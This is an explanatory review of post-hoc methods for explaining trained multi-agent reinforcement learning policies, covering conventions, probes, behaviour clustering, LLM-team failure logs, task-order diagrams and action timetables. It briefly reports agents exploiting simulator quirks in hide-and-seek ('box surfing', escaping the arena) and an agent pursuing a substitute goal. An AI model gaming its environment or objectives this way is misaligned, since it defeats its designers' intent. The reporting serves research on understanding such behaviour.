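# Explaining Learned Multi-Agent Policies by Analysing Behaviour After Training

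## What trained multi-agent policies are and why their behaviour needs explaining

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains controllers for several robots, vehicles or game players that share an environment. The agents act more or less at random at first, and a learning algorithm adjusts them so that actions with good results become more likely. After enough attempts, the resulting neural networks may coordinate very well, but the designer has not specified how they should behave towards each other. Anyone who wants to improve or rely on these networks therefore has to work out what they do after training.

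In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a test environment in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), robots on a grid fetch requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and put them back. At each step a robot receives an *observation*, here the contents of a 3×3 patch of the grid. Its *actions* are to move forward, turn, and load or unload a shelf. A *reward* is a number the environment gives after an action, here only when a requested shelf reaches the workstation. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. Its *return* is the total reward, and its *trajectory* is the full record of states, observations and actions. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

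A robot that sees nine cells can gain a good deal by remembering what it saw earlier. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, therefore defines each agent's policy over its own history *h* of observations and actions. The *joint policy* is the set of all these policies, and the probability of a combination of actions is a product:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

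The product means that once the histories are fixed, each robot picks its action independently of the others. If two robots still coordinate at a junction, they do so either through what they have observed of each other or through what both networks learned in training.

Such rare rewards make learning slow, because a robot that turns into the right aisle receives no reward until much later. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come, so that the algorithm can credit a useful turn immediately. In a simulator the critic can use every robot's position, while each policy is limited to what its own robot's sensors will provide. This arrangement is called *centralised training with decentralised execution* and, according to Amato, is the most common in the field. The robots don't use the critic after training, but its information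 about the whole floor has already shaped their policies.

Agents usually train with partners that come from the same process as they do. This is called *self-play*. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes a loose sense of the term, in which all the agents learn with the same algorithm, from a strict sense, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself.

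### Why several agents are harder to explain than one

When only one robot is learning, an analyst knows whose behaviour to explain. With several, the next state and the reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the robots' actions, and one robot's action may make no sense alone. A robot standing still at the mouth of a corridor could be giving way or stuck, depending on what the other robot is doing. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of robots. Six robots with ten actions each have a million joint actions at every step.

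Shared rewards can also reinforce habits that serve no purpose. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* describes two agents that collect resources for a common score. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks one up. The score rises, and the learning algorithm may then strengthen A's tendency to walk away. An analyst who explains every regular habit in a trained team by its benefits will therefore sometimes be wrong.

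Each agent's surroundings also include the other agents. Suppose, for simplicity, that every robot sees the full state *s*. What robot *i* experiences after taking action aᵢ is an average over what the others might do:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here T gives the probability of the next state s′ under the physics of the warehouse, a₋ᵢ stands for the other robots' actions, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum runs over all combinations of those actions. π₋ᵢ keeps changing during training. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the right answer to an opponent who always plays rock, but only until the opponent learns something else. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the environment stay the same. Freezing the networks at the end of training stops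 π₋ᵢ from changing, but it remains in the formula. If one robot's software is later replaced, a finding about another robot may no longer hold, even though that robot's own software hasn't changed.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, for them to coordinate, such as driving on the right. An experiment in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) showed such conventions forming. Ten agents moved about a grid, earning 1 point for each goal reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. The researchers ran the training 20 times. Some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and the two conventions proved incompatible when an agent from one group joined nine from another. The need to avoid collisions explains why a group has a convention, but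 explaining why it keeps left rather than right would require looking at chance events in its training run.

Agents that learn a private convention in one team can become worse at working with others. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested agents in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm with a centralised critic, had an average return of 18.5 in their original team and 3.0 with ten partners they had never met. Training also raised their collision rate with the new partners to 18 percentage points above that of untrained policies.

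*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes arbitrary conventions as a frequent result of self-play, but the driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did about as well with agents from other training runs as with their own copies, in a comparison of five runs per setting. Perhaps a road layout leaves less for the agents to settle among themselves than an empty grid does. Either way, each team should be tested for private conventions.

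### Readable policies, behaviour and network internals

One response is to build policies that people can read from the start, such as decision trees, short programs or lists of rules. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) separates these *intrinsic* methods from *post-hoc* ones, which explain a policy that has already been trained. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that readable designs scale poorly to complex tasks and many agents, and often reduce performance. Post-hoc methods are also useful because the network often already exists and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

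The drawback of a post-hoc explanation is that it is separate from the policy and can misdescribe it. A decision tree that controls a robot is both the policy and its explanation, but one fitted to a neural network's actions may behave differently from the network. Analysts therefore need to measure the explanation's *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces what the policy does.

Post-hoc analysis can examine a policy's internals or only its behaviour. Analysis of internals studies the signals inside the network, for example by replacing some of them with signals from another run to see whether the action changes. Analysis of behaviour treats the policy as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. It applies to any policy, including one whose supplier will not release the network, but it covers only situations that someone has recorded or staged. Analysis of internals might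 in principle reveal a dependence on some input before it causes trouble, but Poupart and colleagues, who advocate this kind of work, caution that its measures often have limited predictive power. Researchers using either approach have given teams little attention. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most research on explaining reinforcement learning concerns a single agent.

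### Four questions

Explaining a team's behaviour can mean answering at least four questions: what the agents did, what made them do it, what they would do in other conditions, and how often they will fail. Answering one does not answer the others, although reports of trained behaviour easily conflate them.

In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for up to 512 simulated four-legged robots, using gradients from simplified physics models, and then ran it on six real ones. Each robot had a forward-facing depth camera and no radio contact with the others. When two groups met head-on, the robots consistently yielded to the right, although the training objective contained nothing about turning or following.

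Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that yielding right may reduce collisions and speed up progress in a crowd, which would explain why training favoured the habit. The hypothesis does not identify what in the depth image triggers the turn, which a designer would need to know to change the habit. The policy also worked in a real forest, on a narrow bridge and at three more real sites, which is good evidence that it can handle different terrain. However, recordings of robots that all keep right cannot show what would happen if they met a machine that keeps left. In a simulated maze, all 128 robots got through. With 256 to 512 robots, fewer than 3% failed, some because they retreated suddenly at the sight of another robot and fell, others because a leg caught in a fence. Those percentages apply to that maze and those crowd sizes, and nobody could have predicted them just from knowing that the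 robots yield right.

### Two robots in a corridor

A small example shows the gap between what agents did and what made them do it. Two warehouse robots meet in a corridor one robot wide, with recesses halfway along where a robot can pull aside. In a thousand recorded meetings, the robot from the west pulled aside every time. The loading dock is at the east end, so the robot from the east was always carrying a shelf and the robot from the west was always empty. One engineer reading the recordings infers the rule "yield to a loaded robot", while another infers "yield to the robot from the east", and both rules fit every meeting.

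Corridors like this are fairly common. In *Late Autumn* (2026), agents built on large language models rewrote the code of a general multi-robot route planner to suit one warehouse. In that warehouse, 470 of the 691 free cells are in corridors one cell wide, where a robot that stops to pick up or drop off a load blocks every robot behind it.

More recordings would not settle the matter, because in training a robot only ever met a loaded robot from the east or an empty robot from the west. Both rules require it to yield to the first and carry on when it meets the second. Even if a robot breaks its rule with some small probability ε, every recorded action has the same probability under either rule. The likelihood ratio for *n* meetings is therefore 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1 for any *n*. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the explanations after a million meetings are the odds the engineers started with.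 The extra data would only make the estimate of ε more precise. Sorting the recordings into clusters would not help either, since the clusters would contain the same meetings.

Now suppose we stage a meeting that never occurred in training, with the loaded robot coming from the west and the empty one from the east. The eastern robot pulls aside if load decides who yields, and the western one does if direction decides. With ε at 0.05, seeing one robot's action shifts the odds between these two explanations by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. A situation built to see how a fixed policy responds is called a *probe*.

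The probe distinguishes between the two rules on the engineers' list, but there may be other rules. For example, "yield when empty" also fits all thousand recordings and predicts the same probe result as "yield to a loaded robot". Telling these two rules apart requires a different meeting between robots, as the table shows.

| Meeting | "Yield to a loaded robot" | "Yield to the robot from the east" | "Yield when empty" |
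|---|---|---|---|
| East loaded, west empty (all of training) | West yields | West yields | West yields |
| East empty, west loaded | East yields | West yields | East yields |
| Both loaded | Both yield | West yields | Neither yields |
| Both empty | Neither yields | West yields | Both yield |

The network may not contain any of these rules. A loaded robot from the west is an *off-distribution* input, meaning it is unlike the inputs used in training, and the policy's response might vary with speed or distance in a way that is too complicated to state in a short sentence. A single probe is therefore better for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one that fits the result.

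The same problem occurs with single agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the end of the level, which had nearly the same result as pursuing the coin during training, but not later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests agents on "non-distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and a substitute call for the same behaviour, and "distinguishing" levels, where they call for different behaviour. Agents that scored highly on the former could still pursue the substitute on the latter.

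*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) reports a similar case with real robots. Two identical robots had to swap ends of a one-robot-wide corridor with two recesses. In one version both robots ran the same network, and in the other each had its own. In simulation both versions completed all ten runs within 15 seconds, so success rates would not have shown a difference. On real robots the separate networks did as well as before, but the shared network finished only five of ten runs within 60 seconds. Two robots running the same network need some cue to decide which gives way, and position alone could not provide one in this symmetrical layout. The shared network therefore relied on velocity readings. This did no harm in simulation, but on the real robots the readings were noisy, and the robots kept swapping roles near the passage.

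Knowing the rule still does not give a failure rate. Suppose further probes support "yield to a loaded robot". The table then predicts a standoff whenever two empty robots meet, because neither pulls aside, and another when two loaded robots meet and both wait in the recesses. The overall failure rate is a sum over the kinds of meeting *c*:

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

In training, two empty robots never met, nor did two loaded ones, so there were no standoffs. If the warehouse opened a second dock at the west end, and each robot was then loaded half the time regardless of direction, a quarter of meetings would involve two empty robots and another quarter two loaded ones. Half of all meetings would then end in a standoff, even though the policy and the corridor had not changed.

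## What recordings of behaviour reveal

The recordings of the two robots in the corridor showed that the western robot always gave way, but they could not show why. Most analysis of a trained team starts with findings like this, because an analyst needs to know what the agents usually do before choosing a probe. The simplest method is to watch the recordings and count things in them. Newer methods use an algorithm for part of the sorting.

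### Watching agents play hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents by self-play in a physics simulator (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only its own team could unlock it. Each episode lasted 240 steps. During the preparation phase, which took up the first 40% of the episode, the seekers could not move and no agent earned a reward. After that, the hiders received 1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents earned nothing for using boxes or ramps.

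At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to drag ramps to the forts and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. The researchers expected the progression to end there, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

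This "box surfing" exploited a quirk of the simulator that let agents propel themselves even when they were not on the ground. An agent standing on a box could grip it and drive it across the arena. Some hiders found another loophole and left the play area behind a shield of boxes. A designer deciding whether to correct the simulator would want to know about such tricks, but returns alone do not reveal them, because a seeker earns the same reward for spotting a hider however the seeker got into the fort.

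To track the strategies through training, Baker and colleagues hand-picked a few statistics: how far boxes and ramps moved, and how many of them the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and of the episode. Fort building increased the movement and locking of boxes during preparation, and ramp use increased ramp movement afterwards. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly, so someone who saw the graph but not the videos would be unlikely to guess that seekers were riding on boxes. The reward curve was no more informative, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing. The researchers think this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

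Hand-picked statistics also depend on the analyst guessing correctly what to count. In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. A count of forts around the food would have missed this strategy.

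The sequence of six strategies was similar in three training runs, but it depended on the arena. When the researchers removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two stages appeared.

### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues expected watching agents to become impractical as environments grew, so they also designed five "intelligence tests" for a single agent. For four of the tests, they replaced the final layer of networks trained on hide-and-seek with a new one and trained the networks further on each task, which is known as *fine-tuning*. For the counting test, they left the policy fixed and trained only a small classifier on its memory. They compared the results with those of networks that had no earlier training and networks trained by *count-based exploration*, in which an agent earns rewards for reaching situations it has rarely visited.

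| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
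| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as no earlier training, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most interesting, because these agents had trained in a game in which hiders build shelters. "Fort building" correctly describes what the hiders did in the arena, but it does not imply a general ability to build. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills are entangled with the rest of the network and hard to reuse.

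They also tested networks saved during each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, performance rose with every stage, and the final networks did 20% better than the first. Networks from the running-and-chasing stage were extremely good at Object Counting, but later ones lost the ability. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference, and networks from before any tool use did about as well as the others. The abilities the tests measured therefore did not improve steadily across the stages, although the behaviour looks like steady progress on video. However, four of the five tests involve fine-tuning, which changes the policy. These tests measure how good a starting point the network is for further learning, and are weaker evidence about what the original policy would do if a designer used it unchanged.

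### Sorting recordings into clusters

An analyst can have an algorithm look for recurring patterns instead of choosing statistics in advance. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this for agents playing capture the flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. Their algorithm, inspired by models of mouse behaviour, grouped short stretches of play into clusters. One cluster was waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, a tactic that human players also use. Another was following a teammate who was carrying the flag. The agents took up this behaviour and then abandoned it midway through training, so an analyst who had only the finished policies would not have known about it.

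*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), a clustering method specifically for teams. It uses only trajectories and doesn't need the rewards, the policies or a record of which training run produced each trajectory.

MOHBA summarises each trajectory τ in several short lists of numbers, each four or eight numbers long. One list, ω, describes the behaviour of the whole team, and a separate list αᵢ describes the behaviour of each agent *i*. These lists are *latent variables*, meaning quantities that the model infers because nobody can observe them directly. A neural network called the *encoder* reads the trajectory and produces a probability distribution *q* over their values. Another network, π̂ᵢ, then tries to imitate agent *i* given only the state and αᵢ. Training adjusts all these networks to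 maximise

J = E[Σ log π̂ᵢ(aᵢ | s, αᵢ)] − β × (E[Σ KL(q(αᵢ | τ) ‖ p(αᵢ | ω))] + E[KL(q(ω | τ) ‖ p(ω))])

E is an average over the recorded trajectories and over latent values drawn from *q*. The first sum runs over all agents and time steps, and the second over agents. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

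The first term rewards accurate imitation. Since αᵢ stays the same for the whole trajectory, it helps most when it captures something lasting, such as where the agent is heading. The second term links the two levels by penalising the model when an agent's list is hard to predict from the team's list. The third keeps the team's lists close to a distribution p(ω) that the model also learns. Omidshafiei and colleagues built p(ω) from eight overlapping bell curves because this shape produces distinct clusters. β sets the weight of the two penalties relative to imitation.

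The researchers' simplest test had three agents that started in the middle of a plane and earned rewards by climbing any of three equally distant hills. They trained the team 50 times and saved 25,000 trajectories, one every 200 steps. Two of the runs ended with similar returns, but the agents had gone to different hills. The latent variables showed that the teams differed, and that agent 1 behaved the same way in both runs while agents 0 and 2 did not. Other clusters contained early trajectories, in which the agents had not settled on a hill, and trajectories in which all three climbed the same one.

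Analysing both the team and the individual agents is more useful when agents have to coordinate. In a second game, two agents earned rewards if both went to region A, or if one went to A and the other to B, but not if both went to B. Each agent's own lists formed two clusters, one for each region. Those allow four combinations, but the team's lists formed only three clusters, one for each rewarded combination. In one training run, the team kept switching between two clusters, and the agents' separate lists showed that agent 1 was switching regions while agent 0 kept to one.

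Examining a cluster can also reveal a fault. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained four agents that each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. In recordings from a cluster with middling returns, one agent had a reasonably good walking motion while the other three kept their legs still. Four mediocre agents could also have produced middling returns, but that problem would need a different fix.

The evidence that MOHBA's clusters are better than those of simpler methods is mixed. In the hill game, its imitation error was 1.3, compared with 6.9 for a version with only the team's list. But the two versions' clusters were about equally tight: the average distance from a cluster's mean trajectory was 0.17 for MOHBA and 0.18 for the simpler version. The simpler version also found the three clusters in the coordination game, but it could not easily relate the team's behaviour to each agent's.

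The lists also omit a lot. The researchers sorted trajectories from the hill game into five classes by how far apart the agents ended up, and trained a classifier to identify the class from ω alone. It was right 54% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. For classes based on returns, it was right 61% of the time.

### Comparing clusters with human labels

Omidshafiei and colleagues then studied hide-and-seek, for which OpenAI had released saved policies with human descriptions of their behaviour. They took four of these policies, labelled running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence, and recorded 100 trajectories of each with two hiders and two seekers. They shuffled the 400 trajectories, trained MOHBA on them without the labels, and afterwards coloured each trajectory by its label.

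In the resulting plots, the clusters correspond well to the colours, both for the team and for individual agents. Running and chasing is separated most clearly among the seekers. Fort building and ramp defence are slightly closer together than ramp use and ramp defence, although ramp defence developed in response to ramp use. The researchers suggest that this is because seekers have trouble finding the hiders during both fort building and ramp defence.

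This is encouraging, but the comparison is only visual, and *Beyond Rewards* gives no score for the agreement between clusters and labels. Each trajectory is also labelled by the saved policy that produced it, so one from the ramp-use policy counts as ramp use even if no seeker touched a ramp in that game. Any consistent difference between the four policies, such as how fast the agents move, could therefore produce clusters that match the labels. The test also left out box surfing, so it does not show whether MOHBA would have found the strategy that surprised the people watching.

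The analyst's settings also affect the result. For a simulated cheetah whose front and back legs were separate agents, lengthening the lists from four numbers to eight tended to produce more team clusters, and raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 made clusters overlap more. The most prominent clusters reappeared under all the settings tried, so they probably reflect real differences in behaviour. The number of clusters is less informative, so an analyst who reports that a team has six strategies should check whether other settings also give six.

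### Logs of language-model teams

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar methods to teams of large language model agents that exchange written messages while answering questions or writing code. Developers often assign the agents' roles through instructions, so the team's behaviour may not come from joint training. The messages are easier to read than a list of coordinates, but someone still has to work out what went wrong.

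*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 kinds of failure that experts identified by studying 150 logs. They fall into three categories: faults in the system's specification or design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. On a sample of 15 logs, the human annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model using the same definitions reached 0.77 against the human labels, which made it practical to label more than 1,600 logs from seven systems.

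Other researchers now use the list to measure improvement. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) compared conversations between small language models before and after training them to collaborate. The share with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with failures of checking or stopping fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. The share with specification and design failures stayed at about 88%. This suggests that the training improved how the agents dealt with each other but did not reduce the most common kind of failure. But the differences are small, and the labels came from a different language model from the one Cemri and colleagues had checked, so the kappa of 0.77 may not apply.

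Human agreement can also be much lower than 0.88. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience sorted failures into four categories derived from the same list, and their kappa for the main category was 0.62. All three picked the same point in the log 74% of the time. A table of failure types should therefore include a measure of agreement for the logs it describes.

Even perfectly reliable labels would not identify causes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 debates in which language models discussed a question over several rounds and got it wrong. They also examined 500 debates that had ended correctly, using an annotation method that did not reveal the outcome, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both the failed and the successful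 debates, so their frequency in the failed debates is not by itself a good reason to work on the agents' reasoning.

Agreeing too early was a better sign of failure, occurring in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. Sticking to a wrong framing of the question showed the largest relative difference, occurring in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Some of that difference may follow almost by definition, since a group that misunderstands the question until the end will seldom answer it correctly. Pitre and colleagues warn against treating the labels as causal explanations.

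Their study also shows that reading only the failures can mislead. When Pitre and colleagues compared teams on the same questions with and without document search, search cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made errors in reaching consensus less common overall. Yet among failed debates, teams with tools such as document search had a higher proportion of these errors, which could wrongly suggest that tools make agents agree too hastily. Search presumably prevented many failures caused by missing evidence, so consensus errors made up more of the failures that remained.

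### Behaviour missing from the recordings

Many failures are in the logs but easy to overlook. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for language-model teams, found that failed runs often finished without producing an error signal, so searching the logs for error messages would miss them. Analysts also miss failures when they can't get the full logs. Cemri and colleagues had to leave out closed systems for this reason, and their percentages may not hold for those systems.

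Rare behaviour can be missing from recordings by chance. If agents do something in 1% of games, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it never occurs in 100 independent recordings. The hide-and-seek comparison used 100 recordings per policy. Even if one of them had contained such behaviour, a single odd trajectory among 400 would be unlikely to form its own cluster.

More recordings make rare behaviour easier to catch, but they cannot reveal behaviour that never arises under the recording conditions, such as the standoff between two empty robots in the warehouse corridor.

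## Summaries and rules extracted from behaviour, and whether people understand them

Clustering groups similar recordings, but someone still has to watch a few from each cluster to learn what the agents did. Other methods turn recordings into something a person can read, such as a diagram of the order in which agents completed tasks, a timetable of actions, or rules that link situations to actions. All of these methods leave things out, so an analyst needs to check how well the result matches the policy and whether people can use it to predict what the agents will do.

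### Diagrams of task order

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises each episode as a *Hasse diagram*, in which each node is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones. The method suits agents that act on local observations without a shared clock. Each agent's recording gives the order of its own tasks, but an analyst often cannot tell which of two tasks by different agents came first.

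Suppose two robots take part in a rescue exercise with three tasks. Robot 1 helped to remove an obstacle and then put out a fire. Robot 2 helped to remove the same obstacle and then rescued a victim. The algorithm builds the diagram in three steps:

1. It draws a starting node and reads robot 1's list. It adds a node for the obstacle, with an arrow from the start, and a node for the fire, with an arrow from the obstacle.
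2. It reads robot 2's list. The obstacle already has a node, so the algorithm only adds robot 2 to its label. It then adds a node for the victim, with an arrow from the obstacle.
3. It deletes any arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary. There are none here. If a third robot had only helped with the fire, the algorithm would have drawn an arrow from the start to the fire and then deleted it, because the route through the obstacle already puts the fire after the start.

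In the finished diagram, the obstacle comes first, then the route splits into one branch with the fire and another with the victim. No route connects the fire and the victim, so their order is unknown.

A collection of these diagrams, one per episode, can answer three kinds of question. To answer "When does robot 1 put out the fire?", the algorithm finds the fire in each diagram and sorts the other tasks by whether their order relative to the fire is known. It describes every node by true-or-false features, such as whether the obstacle is gone. Then it looks for the shortest logical formula that distinguishes the nodes where robot 1 puts out the fire from the others. A template turns the formula into sentences, using "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. In this example, the obstacle must be removed before robot 1 puts out the fire, and the victim may also need to be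 rescued before then.

To answer "Why doesn't robot 1 put out the fire when no task is complete?", the algorithm compares that situation with ones in which robot 1 did put out the fire, and reports what is missing. The missing tasks are again removing the obstacle and possibly rescuing the victim. To answer "What do the robots do after removing the obstacle?", it lists the tasks that come directly afterwards, which are putting out the fire and rescuing the victim. If the question is what they do after putting out the fire, the answer is only that they may rescue the victim.

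The word "must" is too strong, because the diagrams show only that the robots dealt with the obstacle first in the recorded episodes. The obstacle may have blocked the way to the fire, or the robots may have learned a habit of starting with it. A designer who wants them to reach fires sooner needs to know which, and could find out by opening another path to the fire while leaving the obstacle in place.

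### A hundred episodes, a hundred diagrams

In the largest rescue scenario, nine robots shared seven tasks. The diagrams had 8 nodes each, while the method that Boggess and colleagues used for comparison produced 534 nodes. That method draws a separate graph of task sequences for each robot, so the reader has to work out which robots cooperated with each other.

These figures exaggerate how much smaller the diagrams are. The 534 nodes cover 100 episodes, whereas each diagram covers one, so the hundred diagrams have 800 nodes in total. The 8 nodes in each diagram are the seven tasks plus the start. Any team that completed all seven tasks would get the same count, so we can learn almost nothing about the policy from it. The diagrams are easier to read mainly because the reader looks at one episode at a time.

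Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams are *correct* and *complete*. A diagram is correct if no route through it contradicts the order of tasks in any agent's recording. It is complete if every agent's full list of tasks lies along some route. The proof covers only the recordings of a single episode, so it does not guarantee that the same robots will behave similarly in the next one. In this rescue task they almost certainly would not, since all 100 episodes produced different diagrams.

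The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, puts a number on this. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. The formula works by treating each of the 100 episodes in turn as if it had come last. Its diagram would have been new every time, so the estimate is 100/100, or 1. The true probability could be a little lower, but the robots can't have had a small repertoire. With 1,000 equally likely diagrams, the chance of 100 episodes without a repeat would have been about 0.6%.

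Some of this variety may be superficial. The nodes are labelled with the robots' names, so two episodes can have different diagrams just because a different robot put out the fire. Boggess and colleagues also point out that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. Extra arrows appear when robots come to a joint task from different earlier tasks. This cannot have happened often, because seven tasks require at least seven arrows and the average was 7.88.

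However, the number of arrows is a crude measure, because the diagram would have seven arrows whether one robot did all seven tasks in a row or seven robots did one task each. Six arrow counts therefore do not mean that the team had six strategies.

Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, for predicting future episodes. This doesn't work when every diagram has occurred only once. A pattern shared by all hundred diagrams, such as the obstacle always coming before the fire, would be a better basis for prediction.

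The answers to questions can also become too uncertain to be useful. For the rescue task, the answer to a "when" question contained 9 certain conditions and 2 uncertain ones, compared with 54 conditions from the older method, which cannot express uncertainty. In a warehouse where four robots had 19 tasks, the answer contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so it could not be used to plan a shift. It was this uncertain because the recordings contain little information about the order of events.

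### Timed lists of actions

A different kind of summary records the agents' moves and when they make them. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, applied this idea to a battle in the computer game StarCraft II, in which four tanks had to defeat an equal enemy force. They trained the tanks until they won more than 90% of the time, froze the policy and recorded 1,000 episodes. Their method then shortens the recordings in four steps:

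1. A memory network groups similar events, each consisting of who did what and when, and then groups similar episodes. In this battle, it reduced 37,647 events to 8,012 event patterns and 48 episode patterns.
2. The method divides an episode into short intervals, here about three time steps long, and averages the actions in each so that the most common ones stand out.
3. It discards any action that fewer than two tanks took.
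4. It merges neighbouring intervals that contain the same actions.

The result is a short plan:

| Time steps | Action | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move west | Keep away from the enemy |
| 4–6 | Move south and north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Keep away from the enemy |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrate fire |

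In *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023), the same research group had extracted a very similar plan from a four-tank battle but had not tested it. This time they had the tanks carry out the plan in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. The tanks won 93.2% of the time with the plan and 93.7% with the original policy, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

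Wai and colleagues also altered the plan. When the tanks moved west and north at step 4 instead of south and north, they won 88.1% of battles. A further change at step 8 reduced this to 69.9%. When the tanks did not spread out, they won 19.8%.

Wai and colleagues conclude that the plan faithfully represents the coordination that the policy learned. The results show that the plan is good enough to win this battle and that it depends on spreading out. They are weaker evidence about how the policy works, because the plan is *open-loop*, meaning that the tanks follow a fixed timetable whatever happens. The policy receives new observations at every step, so if something stopped its tanks from spreading out at step 4, it might spread them out at step 5 instead. The drop to 19.8% therefore doesn't measure how badly the policy would do after the same disruption.

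A timetable can win only if the battle goes much the same way each time, and Wai and colleagues describe this scenario as having little randomness. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) investigated the same issue in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of 14 battle scenarios. If the starting position and the effects of actions never vary, a given sequence of joint actions always has the same result, so some fixed sequence must be as good as any policy that reacts to events.

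Ellis and colleagues tested how close SMAC came to this by using two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train policies that received only the time step and the ID of the agent they controlled. These restricted policies did worse overall than policies that received the usual observations, but on several maps the restricted MAPPO policies won as often as the unrestricted ones. On all but four maps, at least one of the algorithms learned a good restricted policy.

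Ellis and colleagues also studied normally trained QMIX policies, trying to predict QMIX's estimates of future reward from the time step alone. The typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. They therefore designed a new version of the challenge with random starting positions and team compositions, in which blind policies no longer learned successfully.

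The tank battle is not one of the 14 maps, but the timetable's 93.2% win rate is evidence that agents can win it without observing the enemy. The network may in effect replay a memorised sequence, or it may respond to the enemy and make similar moves each time because the enemy behaves the same way. Either would produce the same timetable and a similar win rate. Moving the enemy's starting position would help to distinguish them, since only a network that responds to the enemy should adjust its moves.

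Wai and colleagues also extracted plans for two tasks with random object positions. In one, three agents balance a ball on a platform and carry it to a target. The researchers report no win rates for carrying out these plans, which would have been a harder test because a plan that begins "move up and left for ten steps" is unlikely to work when the target is on the right.

### Fidelity and policy graphs

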